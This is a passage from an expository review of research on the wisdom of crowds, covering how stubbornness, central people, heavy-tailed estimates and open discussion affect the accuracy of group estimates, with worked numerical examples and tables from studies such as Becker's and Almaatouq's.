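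Stated confidence was a much poorer guide than resistance. The Zurich students' confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, explained only 3% of the variation in resistance, and selecting the students who said they were most confident did not improve the estimate. The resisters also differed from question to question, apart from some overlap between the border question and the one about rapes. In the 2017 experiment, too, a person's error on one question barely predicted their error on another, with average correlations of 0.04 for count questions and 0.03 for percentages. It would therefore have been very hard to identify the good estimators in advance, although their behaviour on each question gave some indication of who they were.

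*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* distinguishes difficult questions from tricky ones, which lead people to be sure of a wrong answer. In its laboratory experiments, people exchanged answers anonymously, and the groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Most of the learning came from people who were willing to say they were undecided. On a tricky question, the people who keep their answers may be the ones who are wrong. When Becker and his colleagues simulated groups in which inaccurate people revised their estimates less, the mean became less accurate even though everyone had equal ties.

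### Calibration and herding

Pilgrim and Becker's formula for the shift of the group mean also works for errors, if each error is an estimate minus the truth. The shift, in units of the initial standard deviation, is centralisation multiplied by the correlation between influence and error. With equal ties, centralisation comes mainly from differences in stubbornness. If a group's mean is too low, it moves towards the truth when people with higher estimates have more influence.

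To use this formula, we have to know on which side of the truth the group started. Pilgrim and Becker therefore rewrite it using two quantities that do not depend on the side:

- *Calibration* is high when people with smaller squared errors have more influence.
- *Herding* is high when people closer to the group's initial mean have more influence.

Formally, each is a correlation with its sign reversed. Calibration uses the correlation between influence and squared error, and herding the correlation between influence and squared distance from the mean. Their result is equivalent to

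final error of the mean ÷ initial error of the mean = 1 + (herding term − calibration term) ÷ (2 × initial group error)

The calibration term is the members' unweighted average squared error minus their average squared error weighted by influence. The herding term is the same difference, calculated with squared distances from the mean instead of squared errors.

Suppose five people estimate 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the truth is 100. The mean is 80 and the group error is 400. Each person sees the average of the other four and revises once. Four of them have a self-weight of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.9, which gives the stubborn person an influence weight of 0.28 and each of the others 0.18. The result depends on who the stubborn person is:

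| Stubborn person's estimate | Calibration term | Herding term | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −100 | −20 | 78 |
| 70 | −30 | 10 | 79 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 90 | 50 | 10 | 81 |
| 100 | 60 | −20 | 82 |

The person who said 80 is more accurate than the typical member, with a squared error of 400 against an average of 600. But giving that person more influence doesn't help, because their estimate is the same as the group's. The group improves only if the calibration term is larger than the herding term, which means influential people must be more accurate than their closeness to the average alone would make them.

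This is why the 2017 analysis had to allow for people's distance from their neighbours. The raw correlation of 0.41 includes people who were accurate because they were average, and their stubbornness cannot move the mean towards the truth. Even the adjusted figure of 0.25 may include some of this. The adjustment assumes that revisions grow in a straight line with distance, but *Crowd control* found that people give other people's estimates more weight the further these are from their own. (Some other studies have found the opposite at large distances.)

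### How much influence should accurate people have?

Calibration can also be too high. Suppose four people estimate 70, 80, 110 and 120, and the truth is 100. The most accurate person is 10 away, but the mean of 95 is only 5 away. If the person who said 110 gains influence at the others' expense, the mean rises:

| Influence weight of the person who said 110 | Group mean | Distance from the truth |
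|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (equal influence) | 95 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 105 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 110 | 10 |

Above 0.75, the group is worse off than with equal influence, even though all the extra influence has gone to its best member. Pilgrim and Becker say such a group has "the wisdom of the few" instead of the wisdom of the crowd, and find that this risk arises when influence is highly centralised. With equal ties, a group would need very large differences in stubbornness to reach that point.

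Tian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for groups whose members' errors are independent and not biased in either direction. If members differ in accuracy, the group is sure to improve on its simple mean when more accurate people have more influence, as long as influence rises no faster than in proportion to accuracy (1 divided by the variance of a person's error).

Giving more accurate people more influence can make a group's estimate worse than a simple mean. Suppose three people's errors have variances of 100, 110 and 120. The simple mean of their estimates has an error variance of 330 ÷ 9 = 36.7. Influence weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 raise the variance to 47.1, because the group loses some of the benefit of averaging by favouring someone who is only slightly more accurate than the others. Ranking people correctly is enough to improve on the simple mean only when their accuracy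 differs a great deal, for example when the variances are 1, 4 and 9.

Tian and colleagues proved that if less accurate people have more influence, the group estimate always gets worse on average.

These results imply that, with equal ties, more accurate people should be more stubborn. For the best long-run estimate, the share of the distance each person moves towards their neighbours should be proportional to the variance of their own error. In the earlier group of four people and an expert with a quarter of their error variance, the expert's share should be a quarter of the others'. If the others have a self-weight of 0.5, the expert's should be 0.875. The expert then has half of the influence, which is the ideal amount.

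When ties are unequal, the group can improve even if accurate people aren't stubborn, and it may not improve even if they are, because an inaccurate person may have more influence simply by having more ties.

Organisers of Delphi surveys had noticed the pattern before anyone modelled it. In a Delphi survey, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, then answer again. Tian and colleagues cite research in which the "holdouts", who kept their first estimates, were more accurate than both the "swingers", who changed theirs, and the group as a whole.

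### Members can gain while the group loses

People who communicate may become more accurate on average even when their group estimate gets worse. By the identity for changes in error, this happens whenever diversity falls by more than group error rises. Return to the five people who estimated 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and let the stubborn one be the person who said 60. After one revision their estimates are 62.5, 76.25, 80, 83.75 and 87.5:

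| | Group error | Diversity | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| After one revision | 484 | 74.1 | 558.1 |
| Change | +84 | −125.9 | −41.9 |

The least accurate person has pulled the mean away from the truth, from 80 to 78, but the members are more accurate on average. However, the two who started closest to the truth, at 90 and 100, are now further from it.

The gain also depends on when they stop averaging. If they continue until they agree, the stubborn person's influence weight reaches 56% and everyone's estimate ends up at about 71. Individual error then rises from the original 600 to 835, because group error increases by 435 while the loss of diversity offsets only 200 of that.

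When a group starts out very diverse, such a reversal requires a large increase in group error. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* includes simulations of groups of 50 in which individual accuracy improves substantially more than group accuracy.

Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers and checked how members fared. People exchanged only numbers in three of the papers, typed messages in two, and talked face to face in one. In the 90% of trials in which diversity fell, individual error changed more favourably than group error, by an average of about 0.64 times the initial diversity. The two changes also lay close to a straight line with a slope of almost exactly 1, but this mostly follows from the identity, so we learn little about people from it.

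The identity doesn't guarantee that members will become more accurate, so Pilgrim and Becker also looked at everyone who changed their estimate and compared how many had moved closer to the truth with how many had moved away. When the group estimate improved, more people gained than lost in every kind of trial. When it got worse, more people still gained in discussions and in numeric exchange with equal ties. (This measure counts people, not the size of their gains, so a few large losses could outweigh many small improvements.)

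The reanalysis could not test whether calibration and herding explain these results, because Pilgrim and Becker had no way to measure each person's influence. In a discussion, influence depends partly on who talks and who persuades, while in numeric exchange with equal ties it depends on stubbornness, which they say cannot be measured from these data. The self-weights from the 2017 experiment are only a rough substitute. Each comes from one person's revision of one answer, and nearly a fifth fall outside the model's allowed range of 0 to 1.

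Experts might seem to have the most to lose from listening to others. Pilgrim and Becker show that they can still expect to gain if their errors are independent of the group's and they keep enough weight on their own estimate. The best self-weight is

group's error variance ÷ (expert's error variance + group's error variance)

where "group" means the combined estimate of everyone else. If an expert is typically off by 10 and the others' combined estimate by 20, the best self-weight is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, which reduces the expert's typical error to 8.9. With a self-weight of 0.5 it would rise to 11.2. This expert gains only with a self-weight above 0.6.

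In the reanalysis, people in the most accurate quarter were just as likely to benefit as everyone else. Pilgrim and Becker sorted people by their accuracy on other questions, so that a lucky first guess would not make someone look like an expert. But in the 2017 experiment, people's accuracy on one question hardly predicted their accuracy on another. If the same is true of the other data, many people in the top quarter had no special skill at the question being tested, and the result is weak evidence about real experts.

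Star networks were the one exception to the general pattern. When a star's group estimate got worse, the people who revised were no more likely to move closer to the truth than further away. Pilgrim and Becker conclude that even stars posed no systematic risk, because the results resembled both chance and the results of people who revised alone. But the evidence comes from the 13 stars in the 2017 experiment, where group error rose on only about 30 questions. The 39 outer members of a star all respond to the same person's estimate, so their accuracy tends to rise or fall together, and about 30 cases are too few to rule out a moderate harm.

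## When does a central person make the group more accurate?

Much of the theory so far has assumed that people have no overall tendency to guess too high or too low. Under that assumption, a central person of ordinary ability can only make a group less accurate on average. But real estimates are often biased. When the Zurich students estimated the number of murders, their mean was more than four times the true figure.

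In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Abdullah Almaatouq and three colleagues use cases like this to challenge the view that equal influence is better whatever the question, and they report no support for it. If a group's initial mean is inaccurate, a central person who pulls the group away from that mean may help.

### The mean plus one random person

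Their model has one central person and gives everyone else equal influence:

group estimate = ω × central person's initial estimate + (1 − ω) × initial mean

The number ω (omega) measures centralisation. At 0 the group keeps its mean, and at 1 it adopts the central person's estimate. The central person is a random member, so they are no better informed than anyone else.

Almaatouq's team usually sets ω to 1/3. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper with full proofs, explains that this is the long-run value for a large star network in which people give equal weight to every estimate they see, including their own. If everyone instead keeps half the weight on their own estimate, the centre of a large star has about half the influence, so ω is close to 1/2.

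Suppose nine people estimate 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 800. These estimates are heavy-tailed, because one is many times larger than the rest. Their mean is 150, higher than eight of the nine. If someone who said 60 is at the centre and ω is 1/3, the group estimate moves to 60/3 + 2 × 150/3 = 120.

If the truth is 90, the error falls from 60 to 30. If the truth is 200, it rises from 50 to 80.

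The central person helps when the truth is 90 because their estimate and the truth are both below the mean, not because they know more than the others. Seven other people would also have pulled the group down, and only the person who said 800 would have pulled it up. So a randomly chosen central person has an 8/9 chance of pulling the group in the right direction if the truth is 90, but only a 1/9 chance if it is 200.

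*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2021) offers a rule of thumb based on the *truth-side share*, the proportion of members whose initial estimates lie on the same side of the group mean as the truth. A randomly chosen central person should usually make the group more accurate when this share is above 1/2 and less accurate when it is below.

A random centre can also protect a group from an enormous error. In the example, the estimate of 800 contributes 89 to the mean of 150. Eight times out of nine, someone else is the centre and gets the extra influence, so the weight of the 800 falls from 1/9 to 2/27 and its contribution falls to 59.

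### When the rule of thumb fails

A central person who pulls the group estimate towards the truth can still pull it too far. The estimate moves by ω times the distance between the central person's estimate and the mean. The error falls only if this movement is less than twice the distance from the mean to the truth. Otherwise the group estimate ends up at least as far from the truth as before, on the other side.

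With ω at 1/3, the nine possible centres give these results:

| Truth | Truth-side share | Centres who reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8/9 | 8 of 9 |
| 140 | 8/9 | 1 of 9 |
| 200 | 1/9 | 0 of 9 |

When the truth is 140, the mean of 150 is already close, and most of the people with low estimates pull the group well below the truth. Only the person who said 100 makes the group more accurate. When the truth is 200, the person who said 800 pulls the group in the right direction but too far, to 367.

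Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát assume that such overshooting doesn't happen, because groups in experiments moved only part of the way towards the central person. If ω were 0.05, the rule would give the right answer for all three truths in the table. But the star networks in the 2017 experiment sometimes became less accurate even when the central person pulled the group towards the truth. The rule is least reliable when the group starts close to the truth, or when the only people on the same side of the mean as the truth have extreme estimates. A central person who is closer to the truth than the mean always helps, however much influence they have.

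### How lopsided do estimates have to be?

Several studies have found that numerical estimates are roughly *log-normal*, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The wider this curve, the further the mean rises above the median, and the more people are below the mean. (The figures follow from the formula for the log-normal distribution.)

| Standard deviation of the logarithms | Mean ÷ median | Share of people below the mean |
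|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 77% |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 84% |

Suppose estimates are lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and the truth is 100. If the median estimate is 50, the mean is about 82. Only 31% of people are then on the same side of the mean as the truth, so a randomly chosen central person usually makes the group less accurate. If the median is 80, the mean is about 132, and 69% of people are on the same side of it as the truth.

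In that second case, overshooting removes much of a central person's advantage. Almaatouq and colleagues show that when the truth lies between the median and the mean, a random centre in a large group has roughly an even chance of helping. The centre is clearly more likely to help than not when the median is also above the truth, meaning most people have guessed too high. In their simulations of groups of 50, a very wide spread of estimates also favours the centre.

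A stronger result can be proved for extremely heavy tails. Take a group of 50 with ω at 1/3 and a true value of 100. If the central person says less than 160 and somebody else says more than 50 × 160 = 8,000, that guess alone puts the mean above 160. The central person must then pull the group closer to the truth without overshooting it. With some distributions, such guesses become almost certain as the group grows, so the central person almost certainly makes the group more accurate. But these distributions have tails so heavy that they have no finite mean, so an ordinary average would never settle on a value, however many people took part.

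For log-normal estimates, the same proof guarantees at best an even chance that the central person makes the group more accurate, and for any given spread it guarantees nothing once the group is large enough. When the estimates followed a bell curve with its negative values folded back to positive, a randomly chosen central person had at most a 60% chance of helping in any simulation.

### Closer more often, but not closer on average

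When the truth is 90, putting a randomly chosen person at the centre makes the group estimate more accurate in eight cases out of nine. In the ninth, the person who said 800 is at the centre and the estimate rises to 367, an error of 277. Averaged over the nine possible centres, the error is exactly 60, the same as the error of the mean.

The nine possible group estimates average 150, because every member is equally likely to be at the centre. The average distance of several numbers from the truth is never smaller than the distance of their average from the truth. So a random centre can't reduce any group's expected error, however lopsided its estimates are.

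For squared errors there is an exact formula:

average squared group error with a random centre = initial squared group error + ω² × diversity

In the example, this is 3,600 + 53,133/9 ≈ 9,504, so the typical error rises from 60 to about 97. Heavy tails make diversity large, and therefore also the penalty for a random centre. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the plain mean has the smallest expected squared error of all the estimates in their model. Their claim is about how often the centralised group is closer to the truth, not how far off it is on average.

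Whether to judge an estimate by how often it is closer or by the size of its errors depends on what it is for. In a contest where the closest guess wins a prize, as in Plymouth, it makes sense to prefer an estimate that is better eight times out of nine, however far off it is the ninth time. An organisation whose losses grow with the size of its errors gains nothing from a randomly chosen central person.

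### Does the pattern appear in experiments?

To test the theory, Almaatouq's team reanalysed four published experiments, including the Zurich study and Becker's 2017 experiment. The data covered 2,885 people in 99 groups, who produced 687 group estimates across 54 tasks.

For each task, they calculated a score *R* from the initial estimates. *R* is 0 if a bell curve certainly fits the estimates better than a log-normal curve, 1 if the log-normal certainly fits better, and 0.5 if the two fit equally well. Most tasks scored above 0.5.

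Groups were more likely to improve after interaction when *R* was higher. Based on the coefficients in the 2020 version, a typical group had about a 45% chance of improving when *R* was 0.5 and about a 59% chance when it was 0.6. Compared with groups that did not interact, groups that interacted had larger errors when *R* was below about 0.5 and smaller errors when it was above that.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes this as a reversal in the effect of centralisation. However, its analysis treats the initial mean as completely decentralised and any estimate after interaction as more centralised, on the grounds that communication always lets some people become more influential than others. It therefore counts the groups with equal ties in the 2017 experiment as centralised, and doesn't compare stars with networks of equal ties.

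This makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement. Suppose the person who said 800 sees the other estimates, realises the mistake and changes their answer to 100, while nobody else changes theirs. The mean falls from 150 to 72. If the truth is 90, the group has become much more accurate because one person lost influence, rather than because someone gained a lot of it. The reanalysis can't separate this from the effect of a central person.

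The 2017 experiment allows a more direct comparison. Estimates of counts and amounts have no upper limit, so they can have a heavier tail than estimates of percentages. On the count questions, the stars did slightly worse than the groups with equal ties, so the experiment gives no evidence that stars do better when estimates can be heavy-tailed.

The truth-side share may explain why. On those count questions the mean was usually too low, so the truth was on the same side of the mean as the few very high estimates, and most possible centres would have pulled the mean away from the truth. A heavy tail favours a random centre only if the truth and the tail are on opposite sides of the mean. *R* gives no information about which side the truth is on, because it is calculated without the true answer.

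Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát report that in the four reanalysed experiments, most members were on the correct side in 63% of trials and on the wrong side in 29%, with members evenly split in the rest. So *R* may have predicted improvement partly because of the questions the experimenters chose.

There is a possible reason why the truth should often be on the majority's side. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, models people who start from what is typical and adjust for clues, some of which they misread. If an ox is unusually heavy, most people notice that it is heavier than normal, but the mean guess still falls short of the truth. Those who misread the most clues form a tail of low guesses. The truth is then above the mean, away from the tail. Nash found strong support for the model in 3,053 sets of economists' forecasts. (Galton's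 ox fits it less well. The guesses did have a longer tail on the low side, but their mean was exactly right.)

Economists' forecasts and counts of sweets in a jar may differ in this respect. The result also depends on how one measures a heavy tail. Almaatouq's team tried replacing *R* with skewness and kurtosis, two standard measures of a distribution's shape. Both still predicted whether groups would improve after interaction, but neither showed a significant reversal between groups that interacted and groups that did not. A third measure, based only on how slowly the tail thins out, did show a significant reversal.

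### Would the median do better?

A random centre helps in the example by reducing the weight of the 800. Anyone who has all nine estimates can do this without a central person, by choosing a different average:

| Group estimate | Value | Error if the truth is 90 | Error if the truth is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 150 | 60 | 50 |
| Mean with a centre at 60 | 120 | 30 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | 87 | 3 | 113 |
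| Median | 70 | 20 | 130 |

If the truth is 90, the best of the nine possible centres gives the group an error of 23. The median has a smaller error, and the geometric mean a smaller one still. The example therefore gives little support for centralisation, but good reason to avoid the mean when estimates are heavy-tailed. Almaatouq and colleagues themselves note that statisticians prefer the median when there are outliers.

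*Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* points out that the median is also always at least as close to the truth as half of the group's estimates. If the truth is above the median, everyone at or below the median is at least as far from the truth, and the same reasoning applies if the truth is below it. This isn't true of the mean. When the truth is 90, the mean's error of 60 is larger than the errors of eight of the nine people.

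But if the truth is 200, the ranking in the table reverses and the median is the worst of the four. People tend to underestimate large quantities, so the few very high guesses help offset everyone else's low ones, and removing their influence leaves the estimate too low. Stafford reports in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that a large audience's guesses of the number of Roman emperors averaged 19.5, when the answer was 134. Stafford suspects that people counted the famous ones they could remember. If the guesses had the usual long tail on the high side, their median would have been even lower.

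Evidence from other groups is similarly mixed. The median and the geometric mean were far closer to the truth than the mean on the Zurich question about murders, but at Plymouth the mean was more accurate than the median. In *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, where people estimated the values of four jars, the mean and the median were about equally accurate, and the geometric mean was slightly less accurate in almost every comparison.

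The case for the geometric mean is that people seem to represent large numbers on a logarithmic scale, where guessing half the true value is as bad as guessing double. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* measures errors in orders of magnitude for this reason. Groups may also use something like a geometric mean without being told to. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean*, the geometric mean matched the estimates that groups of teenagers agreed on better than the other simple rules did, although each of the other rules came closest in at least two groups.

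Almaatouq's team suggests using records of similar questions to decide how centralised a group should be, since similar tasks tend to produce similar distributions of estimates. But if the records show that people usually guess too low, an organiser can instead correct the group estimate directly. *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds* (2018) found that a mean corrected for known biases stayed accurate whether or not people had seen one another's estimates. This seems a better use of the records than giving extra influence to a random member, whose estimate may be far off.

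An organiser can also correct the bias before people answer. The model in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) predicts that a moderate amount of incorrect information can offset people's tendency to guess too low. Showing everyone a deliberately high number would work much like having a central person whose estimate pulls the group towards the truth. The organiser would still have to know whether the group was likely to guess too high or too low.

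These remedies need an organiser who collects the estimates. In an ordinary conversation, nobody calculates a median, so it still matters who is at the centre.

### How good does a central person have to be?

Organisations don't usually choose their central people at random. Almaatouq's team leaves skilled central people to future research, but expects centralisation to have larger and more consistent effects when more accurate people have more influence.

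We can work out how skilled a central person must be if errors are independent and lean neither way. Suppose everyone except the central person is equally reliable, and the central person of a star has half the influence. In a group of five, the star beats the plain mean if the central person's typical error is less than about 68% of everyone else's. In a group of forty, it must be less than about 27%, because the plain mean of forty people is already very accurate. (These thresholds and the next example follow from the formula for the variance of a weighted average.)

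The central person can be much less accurate and still help the group when everyone else shares a bias that the central person doesn't have. Suppose 39 people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and are on average 0.7 too low, about the size of the error in the 2017 experiment. The fortieth person's estimate is just as variable but has no bias. This person is only a little more accurate than the others, with a typical error of 1.0 compared with 1.2, but putting them at the centre reduces the group's typical error from 0.70 to 0.62.

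Such a person is hard to identify before the answer is known. *The Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, Sohn's forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) uses this case to introduce a compromise, which is to rank people by past accuracy and average the estimates of the best few.

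They tested the idea on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The table gives each method's error as a share of the average person's error, so lower is better:

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best person on the previous question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
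| Small group, chosen on the previous question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small group, chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

(The figures for small groups are averages over groups of two to ten people. For the economists, recent forecasts counted for more in the whole record.)

In both kinds of data, relying on the person with the best record was less accurate than taking the plain mean. Small groups did about as well as everyone, and sometimes slightly better. In the laboratory data, the seven people with the best records had an error of 0.56, a clear improvement on 0.63. Among the economists, three people chosen for their accuracy on the previous forecast were enough to beat the mean of everyone.

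Mannes and his colleagues later published this research as *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). In one of its results, summarised in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the ten economists who ranked best over the previous five quarters were more accurate than the whole panel, and adding more people to the ten made their average less accurate.

Five equally influential people have an effective number of 5, about the same as a star of forty after two revisions. Such a group also can't meet Golub and Jackson's condition that the largest influence weight must approach zero. It can still do well, because its members are better than average and each has only a fifth of the influence. Organisers also don't need to know who is best to choose the five. Mannes and colleagues suggest, from earlier research, that people can reliably identify a group's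 better members but not its best one.

### How long a record?

A longer record should be a better guide to skill, unless skill changes. The whole record was more useful than the latest question in the laboratory data, but not among the economists.

*A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) found a sharper contrast in American and euro-area forecasts. A small group chosen on forecasters' entire records had a squared error 1% higher than the whole panel's, while a group chosen on only the last four quarters had one 16% lower. Perhaps some forecasters are suited to particular economic conditions and lose their advantage when those conditions change.

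People can also be chosen for how much they add to the group, rather than for their individual accuracy. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes measuring this by comparing the group's past performance with and without each person. Someone who is only moderately accurate can score well if they don't share everyone else's errors. In a study of 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, weights based on this measure outperformed both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy.

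Olsson and Loveday tested several versions of this idea, using only the previous quarter to choose people:

| How the group was chosen | Squared error compared with the whole panel |
|---|---|
| Remove people one at a time while this reduces past error | −26% |
| Keep everyone who improved the panel, with equal weights | −11% |
| Keep everyone who improved the panel, weighted by how much | −4% |
| Keep only the best of these, weighted by how much | +22% |

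The last method uses the most detailed information about each person and is the only one in the table that did worse than the whole panel. One quarter seems to be enough to tell roughly who is useful, but not to measure by how much. (The gains may be somewhat flattering, because Olsson and Loveday settled on one quarter after an initial analysis had shown that it worked best.)

All these methods work only if people who are accurate on one question tend to be accurate on the next. That tendency was very weak in the 2017 experiment, so a track record would have been almost no help in choosing a central person.

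People who choose for themselves tend to put too much trust in one expert. Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults about a committee whose five members were typically off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Of the 96, 67 expected the average of the five forecasts to be off by 30, as if errors never cancelled out. In another experiment, 80 students chose which of 11 economists to rely on over 24 rounds of interest-rate forecasts, with higher pay for greater accuracy. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 picked one economist 80% of the time. Those who could also average a few economists did so in 59% of rounds, most often choosing just two, and made slightly smaller errors than the first group. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time.

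## Does open discussion create central people?

When ten colleagues discuss an estimate around a table, one member's initial estimate can have a large share in the group's final answer because that person talks more, is more persuasive, or may be the boss. Freeman's score for the communication network is still 0, because everyone hears everyone else and so all ten have the same number of ties.

When people have equal ties and exchange only numbers, they gain influence mainly by being stubborn, and usually only a little. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker and colleagues argue that conversation doesn't limit influence in this way, because one member could in principle dictate the group's answer.

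### How talk becomes influence

Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, simulated three people discussing an estimate. One person at a time states their current estimate. Each listener then moves their own estimate part of the way towards it, while the speaker's estimate doesn't change.

In the simulations, everyone is equally likely to speak next. Suppose instead that some people speak more often, and that all listeners move the same fraction of the way each time. If the discussion continues until everyone agrees, then on average, over all the orders in which people might speak,

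influence weight = share of speaking turns

Each time someone speaks, every listener passes the speaker the same fixed fraction of their own influence. A person with a share *q* of the turns and an influence weight *s* therefore gains influence in proportion to *q* × (1 − *s*) and loses it in proportion to (1 − *q*) × *s*. The gains and losses balance only when the person's influence weight equals their share of the turns (*s* = *q*).

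Someone who takes half the turns therefore has as much influence as the centre of a star. If the other 19 members of a group of 20 share the remaining turns equally, the group's final estimate is worth at most about 3.8 independent ones. (These results, and the percentages in the next paragraph, follow by arithmetic from the model's rule. Moussaïd and colleagues did not vary how often people speak.)

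The order of speakers matters too. If three people speak once each and listeners move 30% of the way towards each speaker's current estimate, the first speaker's initial estimate has a weight of 41% in the final group mean, the second's 32% and the third's 26%. By the time the third person speaks, their estimate has already moved towards those of the first two. The simulations also showed that people who speak early have more influence on the discussion.

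Over many discussions, people who speak late can gain influence. Moussaïd and colleagues simulated groups in which the same three people discussed 100 questions. After each question, members gave more weight to anyone whose first stated estimate had been sufficiently better than their own initial one. Someone who waits before speaking has already absorbed what the others said, so they look more skilled than they are. Because this leads people to overrate one another, the groups did best when members marked down one another's performance somewhat.

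The best pattern of influence depended on skill. Groups with one good estimator, whose errors were typically a fifth as large as the other two members', did best when the weaker members gave the good one a weight of about 0.9 and the good one ignored them. When all three were equally skilled, they did best with equal weights of about 0.2, but the plain mean of their initial estimates was still more accurate than their discussion. Groups of mixed ability beat the plain mean only after they had learned whom to follow. Moussaïd and colleagues collected no data from people, so these results are predictions about real discussions, not evidence of how they go.

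### Meetings or questionnaires?

In the 1960s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worried about people who dominate discussions. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, wrote that the person who talks the most has a strong influence on a group's opinion, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Dalkey also saw irrelevant talk and the pressure to conform as problems with group discussion.

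RAND's alternative to meetings was the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The group's estimate is a statistic, such as the median of the final answers. Nobody can talk more than anyone else or know which answer came from the boss. In 1968, RAND tested the method on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. Dalkey reported that face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not, while the anonymous procedure usually made them more accurate.

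Gustafson and colleagues found the opposite in 1973. Their participants judged how likely a person of a given height or weight was to be male. Those who wrote down an estimate, talked it over and then estimated again were more accurate than the Delphi groups.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, also favoured discussion. They suspected that the Zurich groups had failed to improve because the students saw numbers without reasons. Delphi is broader than numeric exchange because an organiser can also pass on reasons, which improved accuracy in a 1974 study they cite. Gürçay and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions. Some worked alone and answered twice. Others answered once, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and answered again.

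After chatting, students were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. When students estimated the height of the world's tallest building, which was 2,723 feet, the median error fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 after a chat, but only from 1,770 to 1,673 without one. (Both sets of students earned money for their own accuracy.)

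These results concern individual error, not the group estimate. When Becker and colleagues reanalysed the chats, they found that the group mean had moved closer to the truth in only 55% of trials, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Gürçay and colleagues had no groups that exchanged only numbers, so their experiment can't show whether discussion or exchanging numbers works better.

### One experiment with both procedures

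*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, a working paper that Becker and colleagues last revised in March 2021, reports an experiment directly comparing groups that held discussions with groups that exchanged numbers. They recruited 4,000 people online and divided them at random into 200 groups of 20, with 100 groups of each kind. Each person answered one of ten questions, and ten groups of each kind answered each question.

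Everyone had a minute to give a first estimate. People in the discussion groups then had three minutes in a chat room and 30 seconds to give a final answer. People in the other groups spent the same time looking at all their group's estimates and the average, and revised their own answers four times.

The researchers expected discussion to behave like a centralised network. If so, its success should depend on how many members start on the truth's side of the group mean. They tested the questions beforehand to make sure that this truth-side share would vary. The table shows how often the group mean became more accurate:

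| Where most first estimates lay | Discussion | Numeric exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Same side of the mean as the truth | 69% (36 of 52) | 49% (23 of 47) |
| Opposite side | 40% (17 of 43) | 44% (22 of 50) |
| All trials | 54% (54 of 100) | 45% (45 of 100) |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. The last row includes eight trials in which members were evenly split.)

Discussion did much better when most members were on the truth's side, and the gap between 69% and 40% is unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.01). The 69% is reliably above half, but the 40% is not reliably below it (*p* = 0.22), so discussion clearly helped in the first situation in this experiment, while any harm in the second is uncertain. In the chats that Gürçay and colleagues had recorded, the corresponding figures were 66% and 36%, and the 36% was reliably below half.

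The comparison between the procedures is less certain. Discussion did better by 20 percentage points when most members were on the truth's side (*p* = 0.06), and numeric exchange did better by about 4 points when they were not (*p* = 0.82). Having most members on the truth's side made a difference of 30 points in discussion and 5 in numeric exchange. Calculated from the counts in the table, the gap between those two effects is about 25 points, with a standard error of about 14, which is suggestive but could be due to chance.

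Becker and colleagues also ran regressions that used the exact truth-side share instead of only whether it was above or below half. These results make numeric exchange look more like discussion. In the new experiment, a higher share was reliably associated with more improvement under both procedures, and the effects were similar in size. In the older data, the estimated effect was slightly larger for numeric exchange. The claim that numeric exchange hardly depends on people's initial estimates therefore rests on dividing the trials into those above and below half.

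This could plausibly explain the old disagreement. Researchers who asked questions on which most people were on the truth's side would have found that discussion helps, and others would have found that it hurts. But the evidence comes from 100 discussions of only ten questions. Discussions of 100 different questions would be stronger evidence, because groups that answer the same question tend to make similar mistakes.

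### Numeric exchange fails to help

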